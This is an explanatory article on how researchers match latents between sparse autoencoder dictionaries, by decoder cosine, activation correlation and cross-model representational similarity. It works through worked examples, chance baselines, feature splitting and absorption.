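# Comparing feature dictionaries by direction, activation and low-dimensional plots

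## Feature dictionaries and the problem of matching them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned directions. The full set of directions an SAE learns is its dictionary, which may hold a few hundred entries or more than a hundred thousand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks through their working parts, treat these directions as candidate parts, such as one for Arabic script and another for abbreviations in legal citations. Two SAEs rarely learn the same dictionary, even from the same model and text. To match entries between dictionaries, researchers mostly use the angle between the two directions, the tokens (words or pieces of words) on which each is active, or their positions in a UMAP plot, which draws high-dimensional points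 on a plane so that near neighbours stay near.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Each layer of a language model produces a vector of $n$ numbers, the activation vector $x$, for each token in the text. It is often not possible to interpret this vector by working out what each of its numbers, or neurons, responds to, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

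One explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap rather than being perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small artificial networks. The overlap causes interference, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a readout of one feature picking up others present on the same input. When few features are present at once, the interference is rare and small enough for a nonlinear readout to suppress.

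Training an SAE is a way of searching for those directions with nothing to go on but a large sample of activation vectors. The SAE has two halves. The encoder turns $x$ into $m$ non-negative numbers, where $m$ is usually larger than $n$, and the decoder turns those numbers back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

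Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of component $i$. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with $x$, adds a bias, and applies $\sigma$, a function that sets most of the $m$ resulting numbers to zero. In the simplest design, ReLU, $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. TopK designs keep only the $k$ largest values, and JumpReLU designs keep only values above a learned threshold. The resulting value, $f_i(x)$, is the activation of component $i$ on that token. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_i$, and the component contributes $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training reduces the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Most designs without a fixed $k$ also penalize the activations, so that the SAE reconstructs each vector from few components.

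A dictionary of three directions in the plane shows why this leaves room for disagreement. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, with no bias. The vector $(1.2, 1.6)$ equals both $1.2\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_2$ and $2\,d_3$. A penalty on the sum of the activations is lower for the second reconstruction, where the sum is 2 rather than 2.8. But a narrower SAE that had not learned $d_3$ would reconstruct the vector just as well from $d_1$ and $d_2$.

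A latent is one learned component of an SAE, consisting of an encoder row, a decoder direction and activations. A feature is the property of the input or of the model that a latent may capture. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, while Bricken and colleagues, like much of the earlier literature, call the latent itself a feature. The older usage is convenient, but it implies that each latent captures exactly one property, and much of the difficulty in matching dictionaries comes from cases where that is false.

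### Order, scale and common space

The position of a latent in its dictionary is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) illustrate this with a shuffled SAE in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Permuting the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns in the same way leaves the SAE's function and latents unchanged, though its weights look quite different. A shared index is therefore no reason to match latent 45 of one dictionary with latent 45 of another.

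Scale is partly arbitrary too. In a ReLU SAE, doubling an encoder row and its bias doubles the activation, and halving the decoder direction cancels the change exactly. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that, without a constraint on scale, training could defeat the sparsity penalty by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction, leaving the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by holding decoder directions to length one, which is now standard. If a dictionary does not follow this convention, one can rescale its directions before comparing it with another. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count two dictionaries as equivalent when their directions agree up to a reordering and a separate non-zero scaling factor for each direction.

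Besides order and scale, dictionaries can differ in their seed, their width, and the layer and model they describe. The seed is the number that fixes an SAE's random starting weights. Training with a different seed can produce a different dictionary because, as Paulo and Belrose note, the training objective has many local optima. Width is the number of latents. SAEs that differ only in seed or width still reconstruct the same activation vectors, coordinate by coordinate, so their directions lie in the same space. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early and small language model. They relied on this shared space to move latents from one SAE to another without transforming them. The decoder biases of these SAEs were also nearly interchangeable.

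Dictionaries from different models have no common space. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two one-layer language models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. Training gives no reason for neuron 17 in one model to play the same role as neuron 17 in the other, so an angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other would be meaningless, even though it could be computed because both models had 512 neurons at the point of comparison. Bricken and colleagues instead compared the latents using the text that both models process and the vocabulary from which both predict the next token.

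Layers of a single model fall in between. In most language models each layer adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream, so the vectors at layers 19 and 20 have the same coordinates and much of the same content. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) used this to match latents across the layers of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, from the SAE weights alone. The vectors grow longer with depth, and the thresholds of the JumpReLU latents grow with them. The paper therefore divided each encoder row by its latent's threshold and multiplied the latent's decoder direction by the same threshold. This left the SAE's output unchanged but restored the difference in scale between layers, which improved the matches. Matching still mostly failed before about layer 10, where a language model that compared written descriptions of the paired latents judged almost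 none of them to have the same meaning.

The success in later layers may also be partly due to shared initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the collection used for this work, started from the same seed. Two dictionaries with the same starting weights may resemble each other, and even have similar latents in similar positions, for reasons that have little to do with the model.

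### Splitting and absorption

A reordering can only match two dictionaries if each latent has one counterpart, and there are two well-documented ways for this to fail.

In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller one. The term comes from an example involving base64, a scheme that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In a dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, apparently active on every token of such strings. A dictionary of 4,096 latents for the same model had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that decode to ordinary ASCII text. A dictionary of 16,384 latents had many more. The three latents together cover what the single one covered, so none of them alone is its match.

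Bricken and colleagues saw latents merge as well as split as dictionaries grew wider, and Leask and colleagues explain why this can happen. A wider dictionary therefore does not simply subdivide the one before. Suppose a small SAE has three latents for colours and three for shapes. A larger one can have nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and so represent a blue square with one active latent instead of two. Its "blue square" latent partly matches the small dictionary's "blue" and "square" latents but fully matches neither.

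Splitting can improve the training objective even when the data has no finer structure, so finer latents may not reflect finer structure in the model. Shi and colleagues report an example constructed by Makelov and co-workers, in which the data came from two clusters of points in a 100-dimensional space. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents.

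Feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs, is harder to notice. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE for Gemma 2 2B in which latent 6510 appears to detect tokens that start with S but does not activate on "short". Latent 1085 activates on variants of the word "short", and its decoder direction contains a component of the "starts with S" direction. That component is only about a fifth as large as in latent 6510, but latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

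The sparsity penalty causes absorption whenever one feature implies another. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength 1 on the token "short". Two separate latents reconstruct the sum exactly, with activations that add up to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them also reconstructs it exactly, with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty is lower as long as the "starts with S" latent is inactive on that token. Chanin and colleagues saw the same effect in an artificial setting with four known features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only alongside another. This complicates matching, because the absorbing latent in the example lies at 45 degrees to the "short" latent of a dictionary without absorption, while the two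 dictionaries' "starts with S" latents may point in exactly the same direction and still be active on different sets of tokens.

### Three senses of "the same feature"

"The same feature" can therefore mean at least three things. Two latents may have the same direction: they add the same vector, up to scale, to the reconstruction. The usual measure is the decoder cosine, which needs only the weights of the two SAEs. Two latents may also be active on the same tokens, which one can check only by running both SAEs over the same text; measures of activation similarity differ in whether they use all the tokens or, as masked activation similarity does, only those where one of the latents is active. Finally, two latents may have the same effect on the output. Suvorikova and colleagues define this by subtracting a latent's contribution from the activation vector, letting the rest of the model run,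 and recording how its output changes. Two latents agree in this sense if their removal shifts the output in the same way across many inputs. (Some researchers also compare written descriptions of latents, but that brings in the quality of the descriptions.)

Two latents for base64 text can be similar in direction and effect but respond to different tokens. Bricken and colleagues found that the base64 latents cluster tightly by direction, yet the one for letters and the one for digits respond to largely different tokens. Both raise the probability of plausible base64 continuations, though the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits, because two digits in a row would normally have formed a single token. I see no reason to treat any one of these comparisons as the correct one without knowing what the match is for.

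Some researchers compare dictionaries to find out whether latents are real units of a model. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They doubt that SAEs find such a set; a latent for "Einstein" in one of their dictionaries decomposed into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Comparing SAEs trained with different random seeds tests uniqueness, and Paulo and Belrose found that two such SAEs for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their latents. But a latent without a counterpart is not necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) argue that latents which don't reappear often belong to a small shared subspace that each training run divides up differently.

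Other researchers want matches for practical reasons. Song and colleagues point out that without reliable matches, researchers must repeat the work of interpreting latents for every new SAE. Steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activation vectors, and ablation, which removes a latent's contribution, also need a well-defined target. Absorption can make an apparently perfect match misleading for these purposes. Copying the label "starts with S" to latent 6510 from a dictionary without absorption will overstate which tokens the latent covers. Switching off latent 6510 to remove the model's information about the first letter will change nothing on "short", where the latent is already inactive. When Chanin and colleagues ablated latents on that token, latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter.

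## Cosine similarity between decoder directions

The usual way to match latents is to compare the directions they add to the reconstruction. If $a_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$ in dictionary A, and $b_j$ that of latent $j$ in dictionary B, their decoder cosine is

$$\cos(a_i, b_j) = \frac{a_i \cdot b_j}{\lVert a_i \rVert \, \lVert b_j \rVert}$$

It equals 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The maximum cosine similarity of a latent is its highest decoder cosine with any latent of the other dictionary:

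$$\mathrm{MCS}(a_i, B) = \max_j \, \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Take a dictionary A with two directions in three dimensions and a dictionary B with three. Their cosines are:

| | $b_1 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | $b_2 = (0, 0.96, 0.28)$ | $b_3 = (0, -0.6, 0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2 = (0, 1, 0)$ | 0.6 | 0.96 | −0.6 |

The two latents of A have maxima of 0.8 and 0.96, with a mean of 0.88. The three latents of B have maxima of 0.8, 0.96 and 0, with a mean of 0.59. The means differ because B contains a direction unlike anything in A, which lowers only the mean taken over B. Any summary of maximum cosines therefore has to state which dictionary it starts from. (Two latents can also share the same best partner.)

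Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, applied the measure to SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. Latent 1290 of the larger SAE has a cosine of 0.99 with latent 0 of the smaller one, and both are strongly active on the token "with". The closest match for latent 903 of the larger SAE, which is active on "make sure", is a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine of only 0.352. Bussmann and Leask chose decoder cosine partly because it takes much less computation than comparing activations.

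Every latent has a nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, even when the match is poor. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific papers' abstracts, where a single vector summarises each abstract. In their astronomy dictionaries, latents for "Lyman Break Galaxies" and "Lemaitre-Tolman-Bondi Models" had the same nearest neighbour in a smaller dictionary, a latent for "Luminous Blue Variables". The three topics have little in common except their similar abbreviations (LBG, LTB and LBV).

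### From known features to larger dictionaries

The measure comes from experiments on artificial data built from known directions. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) describes training SAEs on such data to see how many of the directions they would recover. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, in *Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides on their work from early 2023, call the average of the best cosines the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS.

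Real language models have no list of known true features, so researchers compared each dictionary with larger ones instead. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* plots MMCS with the true features and MMCS with larger dictionaries for artificial data. In the toy models, a close match in a larger dictionary was a good sign that an SAE had found a true feature. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* applied this reasoning to small language models, where nobody could check it against known features. However, two SAEs trained with the same objective can share its biases, such as a tendency to split or absorb features, and agreement between them would not reveal this.

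### Decoder against encoder

One could instead compare the latents' encoder directions. Nanda (2023) explains in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* that a latent's decoder direction represents the feature, while its encoder direction detects it. The two differ because, to detect a feature well, the encoder direction has to avoid responding to other features that overlap with it.

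Two latents can have the same decoder direction but different encoder directions. Suppose an SAE has decoder directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. An encoder direction that responds to the first feature but not the second must have a dot product of 1 with $d_1$ and 0 with $d_2$, which gives $(1, -0.75)$. Its cosine with $d_1$ is 0.8. Now suppose a second SAE has the same $d_1$ but a different second direction, $(0.6, -0.8)$. The encoder direction for the first feature becomes $(1, 0.75)$. The two latents for that feature have a decoder cosine of 1 but an encoder cosine of 0.28.

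Trained SAEs show this kind of gap between the encoder and decoder directions of a single latent. Nanda trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer model and found a median cosine of 0.5 (60 degrees) between the two directions, excluding latents that are hardly ever active. O'Neill and colleagues measured a mean of 0.57 (about 55 degrees), even though they had started training with the two directions parallel. The gap tended to be slightly larger for latents with close neighbours in the dictionary, as one would expect if interference causes it. Zhang and Wang (2026) surveyed more than 600 SAEs in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* and reported smaller angles, between 24 and 50 degrees (cosines of about 0.91 and 0.64).

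The latents that Nanda left out, about 60 per cent of his dictionary, are an extreme case. Each was active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all had almost the same encoder direction, while their decoder directions were scattered. Matching by encoder would make thousands of them interchangeable. A second SAE with a different seed had a similar group, and the average encoder directions of the two groups had a cosine similarity of 0.96. Nanda could not work out what the direction meant, and removing these latents barely affected the reconstruction, so a direction can recur across dictionaries without being an obviously useful feature.

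Zhang and Wang also give a geometric argument for comparing latents by decoder direction rather than encoder direction. Activation vectors cluster around a common mean direction, so a latent whose encoder direction was close to that mean would be active on almost every token. Sparsity therefore pushes encoder directions to be nearly perpendicular to the mean, and Zhang and Wang conclude that this requirement determines encoder directions more than meaning does. But they measured median angles to the mean of 88–93 degrees for encoder directions and 90–94 degrees for decoder directions, which are nearly the same. In a space of several hundred dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are within a few degrees of perpendicular. Zhang and Wang have more direct evidence from written descriptions of the latents. Latents with higher decoder cosine similarity tend to have more similar descriptions,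 with a moderate rank correlation of 0.42.

Some researchers require both the decoder and encoder directions to agree. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) follow Paulo and Belrose in pairing the latents of two SAEs one to one, once by decoder and once by encoder. They count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines exceed 0.7. Checking the encoder as well is useful because it largely determines when a latent is active, so latents with the same decoder direction may still respond to different tokens. Zhang and Wang found that such pairs are common within single dictionaries. Among pairs with decoder cosines above 0.7, the average encoder cosine was 0.66 for most of the dictionary and only 0.43 for the quarter of latents that contribute most to the total activation.

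Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on the MNIST handwritten digits with three different seeds. In one common training set-up, 48 per cent of latents had a decoder partner above 0.7 in another SAE, but fewer than 2 per cent counted as shared under the stricter test. Part of the drop comes from the stricter test's one-to-one pairing, which the 48 per cent figure does not require. The stricter test can also reject good matches because, as the two-dimensional case above shows, a difference in neighbouring latents is enough to make the encoders differ. It is a sensible test of whether two SAEs have learned the same detector, but decoder cosine is a better measure of whether they have learned the same direction.

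### What chance produces

In three dimensions, the cosine between two random unit vectors is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, so one pair in ten has a cosine above 0.8. High cosines become much rarer as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. If we rotate the space so that the first vector is $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates sum to 1 and, by symmetry, have equal averages, so each averages $1/d$. The cosine has a mean of zero, also by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. For large $d$, its distribution is nearly normal.

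A maximum cosine is the best of $m$ such draws, where $m$ is the size of the other dictionary. The chance that a normal variable exceeds $z$ standard deviations falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$. The best of $m$ draws lies near the point where this chance reaches $1/m$, at $z = \sqrt{2 \ln m}$. The best cosine to expect by chance is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln m}{d}}$$

With $d = 768$, the size of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, and $m = 24{,}576$, the formula gives 0.16. This is a slight overestimate, and a more exact calculation gives a median of about 0.14. The number of dimensions matters far more than the size of the dictionary, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the dictionary size.

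This helps to explain a histogram from the early replication on small transformer language models, which compared a dictionary of 1,024 latents with one of 8,192, both trained on a layer of 128 neurons. The maximum cosines formed two peaks, one near 1 and one near 0.3. With $d = 128$ and $m = 8{,}192$, the formula gives 0.38, and the more exact calculation puts the peak for random directions at about 0.32. Random dictionaries of the same sizes produce nearly the same histogram below 0.5, so the latents in the lower peak were no closer to the larger dictionary than random vectors would be. They may have been noise, or real features that the larger dictionary had missed, and the cosines don't show which.

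The value 0.3 has no special significance outside that layer. In 768 dimensions, it is about twice the highest cosine similarity expected by chance between one direction and a dictionary of 24,576 latents.

### Why real dictionaries need their own baseline

The "make sure" latent shows the limits of this calculation. For a dictionary of 768 random directions in 768 dimensions, the formula gives an expected best cosine of 0.13. The latent's best was 0.352, nearly ten standard deviations from zero and far more than chance would explain. Bussmann and Leask still treat the latent as having no counterpart, and they have good reason to. The smaller SAE is missing something, because on text where the latent is active, its squared reconstruction error rises by 0.589, compared with only 0.293 in the larger SAE.

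The calculation assumes that directions spread evenly over the whole space, and the directions of a trained decoder do not. Training reduces squared error, which favours directions along which the activation vectors vary most, and latents with related meanings often share a component. One can measure the crowding. For unit vectors, let $C_A$ be the average of $a_i a_i^\top$ over dictionary A, and $C_B$ the corresponding average for B. The mean squared cosine over all pairs is then

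$$\overline{\cos^2} = \mathrm{tr}(C_A C_B)$$

This equals $1/d$ if either dictionary's directions are spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions, and $1/r$ if both dictionaries' directions are spread evenly over only the same $r$ dimensions. Its reciprocal is therefore a rough count of the dimensions the two dictionaries effectively share.

A reader of Nanda's post did a similar calculation within Nanda's dictionary, using the latents that are active reasonably often. The cosines between their directions had a variance of 0.002, compared with 0.0005 for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. The directions were as crowded as random ones in about 500 dimensions, so the best cosine to expect by chance is roughly twice what it would be for random directions in 2,048. Crowding differs between SAEs. Jedryszek and Crook found an average absolute cosine of 0.043 between latents in an SAE trained on Pythia-70M,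 a small open language model, compared with 0.035 for random directions in 512 dimensions. When they allowed each token 320 active latents instead of 40, the average fell to about the random level.

No single correction will therefore work for every dictionary, and the baseline has to come from controls. One control is to draw random vectors with the same covariance as the decoder directions and compute their maximum cosines. This accounts for crowding in the dictionary as a whole but not for tight groups, such as the base64 latents that Bricken and colleagues found. Another control is to find each latent's nearest neighbour within its own dictionary, as O'Neill and colleagues did. If a latent is as close to that neighbour as to its best match in the other dictionary, the match may identify a family of related latents but not the right member.

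### Sign, centring and scale

Jedryszek and Crook use the absolute value of the cosine, so opposite directions count as a perfect match. In the three-dimensional example, this raises the maximum for $b_3$ from 0 to 0.6, because $b_3$ points partly away from $a_2$. Song and colleagues' rule for equivalent dictionaries also ignores sign, since its scaling factors can be negative. Ignoring sign suits methods such as principal component analysis, where the sign of a direction is arbitrary. In an SAE, the activations are never negative, so a latent can only add its direction. Two latents with opposite decoder directions therefore have opposite effects on the reconstruction, and the signed cosine is the better choice. The absolute value has little effect on the chance level, since it only doubles the number of draws. For 768 dimensions and 24,576 latents, the formula gives 0.168 instead of 0.162.

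Centring, which means subtracting an average vector before computing cosines, matters a lot for activation vectors because their common mean makes them all look alike. It matters much less for decoder directions because the decoder bias can supply the common part of the activations. The decoder directions that Zhang and Wang measured were nearly perpendicular to the mean activation, and the average cosine between different latents in Nanda's dictionary was only 0.0026.

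Stretching some dimensions of the space more than others can completely change how well two directions match, although rotating the space leaves their cosine unchanged. For example, the directions $(0.96, 0.28)$ and $(0.96, -0.28)$ have a cosine of 0.84. If the activation vectors vary four times as much along the first coordinate as along the second, dividing the first coordinate by four evens out the variation. The directions become $(0.24, 0.28)$ and $(0.24, -0.28)$, with a cosine of −0.15. Whitening evens out the variation in every direction. It replaces the dot product $a^\top b$ with $a^\top \Sigma^{-1} b$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, in both the numerator of the cosine and the vector lengths. This gives less weight to the dimensions with the most variation, where decoder directions tend to crowd.

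One good argument for the ordinary dot product is that SAE training measures error by ordinary squared distance. But the dot product may not reflect what a direction does in the model, because later layers may amplify some dimensions and make no use of others. Preprocessing can also change cosines by rescaling the dimensions. O'Neill and colleagues gave their embeddings zero mean and unit variance before training, so their cosines describe the standardised space and might differ in the original one.

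### The 0.7 threshold

Researchers need a cut-off to turn cosines into a list of matches, and many use 0.7. Bussmann and Leask call their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because adding latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one mostly stopped helping at around that value, and because it is close to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$, the cosine of 45 degrees. Two vectors with a higher cosine than that are closer to parallel than to perpendicular. With this cut-off, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE counted as new.

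A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a loose standard for treating two decoder directions as the same. When two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.7, only 49 per cent of the squared length of one lies along the other, and the remaining 51 per cent is perpendicular. Chance matches are not a problem at this threshold, because random directions in 768 dimensions essentially never reach it, and crowding of the kind measured in Nanda's dictionary would not change that.

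A threshold just above $1/\sqrt{2}$ is preferable because it prevents a latent from matching two perpendicular directions. The squared cosines between a unit vector and two such directions add up to at most 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2. At a threshold of 0.7, a latent can still match both. For example, the latent that absorbs "starts with S" into "short" lies at 45 degrees to both directions, so it would count as a match for each, even though they are perpendicular to each other.

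It's hard to choose a better cutoff from individual latents. Bussmann and Leask copied latents into a combined SAE and retrained only its decoder. One latent ended up with a cosine of 0.73 to its original, yet it still raised the probability of largely the same tokens. O'Neill and colleagues found pairs with cosines above 0.95 whose descriptions had little in common, such as "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" in the astronomy dictionary and "Subgraphs and their representations" in the computer science one. The ten pairs of this kind also had an average activation similarity of 0.91, so the descriptions may be too narrow. A language model wrote each one from abstracts in a single field and could have missed something more general that both latents respond to.

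Results can depend on the cut-off, so reporting the full distribution of maximum cosines or repeating the analysis at several cut-offs is safer. Zhang and Wang counted redundant latents within a dictionary using a main cut-off of 0.7, and repeated the count at cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.9.

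## Similarity of activations over all tokens

Unlike decoder cosine, comparing activations takes account of when latents are active and works for dictionaries that don't share a space. Researchers run the two SAEs over the same $n$ tokens and record every activation. A latent of dictionary A is then represented by a list of $n$ numbers, $u = (u_1, \dots, u_n)$, and a latent of dictionary B by a second list, $v$. Both lists are mostly zeros.

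### Three scores

The most common score is the Pearson correlation, where $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ are the averages of the two lists:

$$r(u, v) = \frac{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)(v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (u_t - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2}}$$

The uncentred cosine is the same formula without the averages:

$$c(u, v) = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t v_t^2}}$$

Jaccard overlap ignores the strength of the activations. It is the number of tokens on which both latents are active, divided by the number on which at least one is:

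$$J(u, v) = \frac{|\{t : u_t > 0 \text{ and } v_t > 0\}|}{|\{t : u_t > 0 \text{ or } v_t > 0\}|}$$

Take two latents with these activations on ten tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $v$ | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The products sum to $2 \cdot 3 + 6 \cdot 6 = 42$ and the squares in each list sum to 49, so the uncentred cosine is 42/49, or 0.86. Each list averages 1.1 over the 10 tokens. Centring subtracts $10 \times 1.1^2 = 12.1$ from both the numerator and the denominator, which gives a Pearson correlation of 29.9/36.9, or 0.81. At least one latent is active on four tokens, and both are active on two of those, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.5. The Jaccard overlap is much lower because it counts every active token equally, whereas token 5 alone contributes 36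 of the 42 in the cosine's numerator.

Real latents are much sparser than this. Adding 990 tokens on which both latents are inactive leaves the cosine and the Jaccard overlap unchanged but raises the Pearson correlation to 0.857, the same as the cosine to three decimal places. In general, the two are related by

$$r = \frac{c - ab}{\sqrt{(1 - a^2)(1 - b^2)}}, \qquad a = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar u}{\lVert u \rVert}, \quad b = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

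and $a^2$ is never larger than the fraction of tokens on which the latent is active. If two latents are each active on one token in a thousand, $r$ and $c$ therefore differ by at most about 0.001. The choice matters for latents that are active often. Two unrelated latents, each active at a constant strength on a random half of the tokens, have a cosine of 0.5 but a correlation of 0.

All three scores fall when one latent covers only part of what the other covers. Suppose both latents have constant strength when active, and one is active on a fraction $q$ of the other's tokens. The Jaccard overlap is then $q$ and the cosine is $\sqrt{q}$. If a latent splits into three equal parts, each part has a cosine of 0.58 with the original, which is one reason to restrict the comparison to active tokens.

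### Matching latents between models

None of these scores depends on the coordinates of a model's internal space. Each list has one entry per token, so the two models can differ in width, depth or architecture, provided they process the same text.

Bricken and colleagues used the Pearson correlation to compare A/1 and B/1, dictionaries of 4,096 latents each from their two one-layer models. For each latent in A/1, they found the most highly correlated latent in B/1. The median of these best correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the models' neurons in the same way. This comparison somewhat favours the latents, because each latent had 4,096 candidate partners and each neuron had only 512. The two latents for Arabic script had a correlation of 0.91. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some latents had no close match because the models had learned different features or the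 dictionaries had split the same features differently. Latents with highly correlated activations can still affect the output differently, since at least one closely matched pair had opposed output weights.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer in which each token can draw directly on all earlier ones, with Mamba-130M, which carries a running state forward from one token to the next. Both models learned from the same text and divide it into the same tokens. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. For each Pythia latent, they computed the correlation with every latent at every Mamba layer over a million tokens, and kept the highest.

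The best match among almost 590,000 candidates will have a fairly high similarity even by chance, so they repeated the search with a random SAE of matching size and sparsity. They also ran two comparisons that kept the architecture the same, one with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed and one with new SAEs for the same Pythia model.

| Source of the candidate partners | Average best correlation |
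|---|---|
| New SAEs for the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| A second Pythia model with a different seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAE | 99 per cent chance of being below 0.196 |

Changing the architecture from a second Pythia to Mamba lowers the average best correlation by only 0.044, less than a quarter of the 0.194 lost by retraining the SAEs alone. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's latents, the best correlations in Mamba and in the second Pythia differed by less than 0.05. Neurons matched far less well, with an average of 0.291 against a random level of 0.078. As with maximum cosine, the result depends on the starting dictionary. Starting from Mamba's latents gives an average of 0.74, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba having a larger share of simple latents.

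Simple latents score higher because their activations have fewer ways to differ. Latents with correlations near 1 were typically active on one particular token. A pair for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. Latents for broader themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and Wang and colleagues often found that both latents in such a pair had the same theme but were most active on different examples. A pair related to the verb "to be" scored only about 0.3. Most latents below roughly 0.2 had no clear meaning. Because a low correlation can mean a missing counterpart, a complex feature or noise, Wang and colleagues could not identify any latent as specific to one architecture.

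### Comparing the arrangement of paired directions

After pairing the latents of two models by their activations, one can make a limited comparison of their decoder directions by measuring the angles between directions within each model and comparing those angles across the models. If the directions for "king" and "queen" are close together in one model, their partners may also be close together in the other.

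In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each latent with the latent in the other model whose activations correlated most with its own. They ordered the decoder directions of both models to match these pairs, then compared the two ordered sets using measures that do not change when either space is rotated.

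Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two directions within a dictionary, $D_{ij} = \lVert a_i - a_j \rVert$, does the same for their partners in the other dictionary, and takes the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Suppose one dictionary has directions at 0, 30 and 90 degrees in the plane, and their partners lie at 100, 130 and 190 degrees. Each direction has a cosine of −0.17 with its partner, but the distances within the two sets are identical (0.52, 1.41 and 1), so RSA gives 1. The score also depends on correct pairing, and swapping the partners of the first two directions lowers it to 0.5.

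Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each set of directions to the dimensions along which the directions vary most. It then finds a weighted sum of coordinates in each space such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the paired latents. It repeats this for further weighted sums and averages the correlations. SVCCA tolerates more differences between the spaces than RSA because it can stretch the remaining dimensions as well as rotate them.

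The clearest results came from middle layers. Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 when the same latents were paired at random. RSA may be lower than SVCCA partly because most decoder directions in spaces of this size are nearly perpendicular, so most distances are close to $\sqrt{2}$ and small differences decide their ranking. Layer 0, the first layer of each model, did no better than random pairing.

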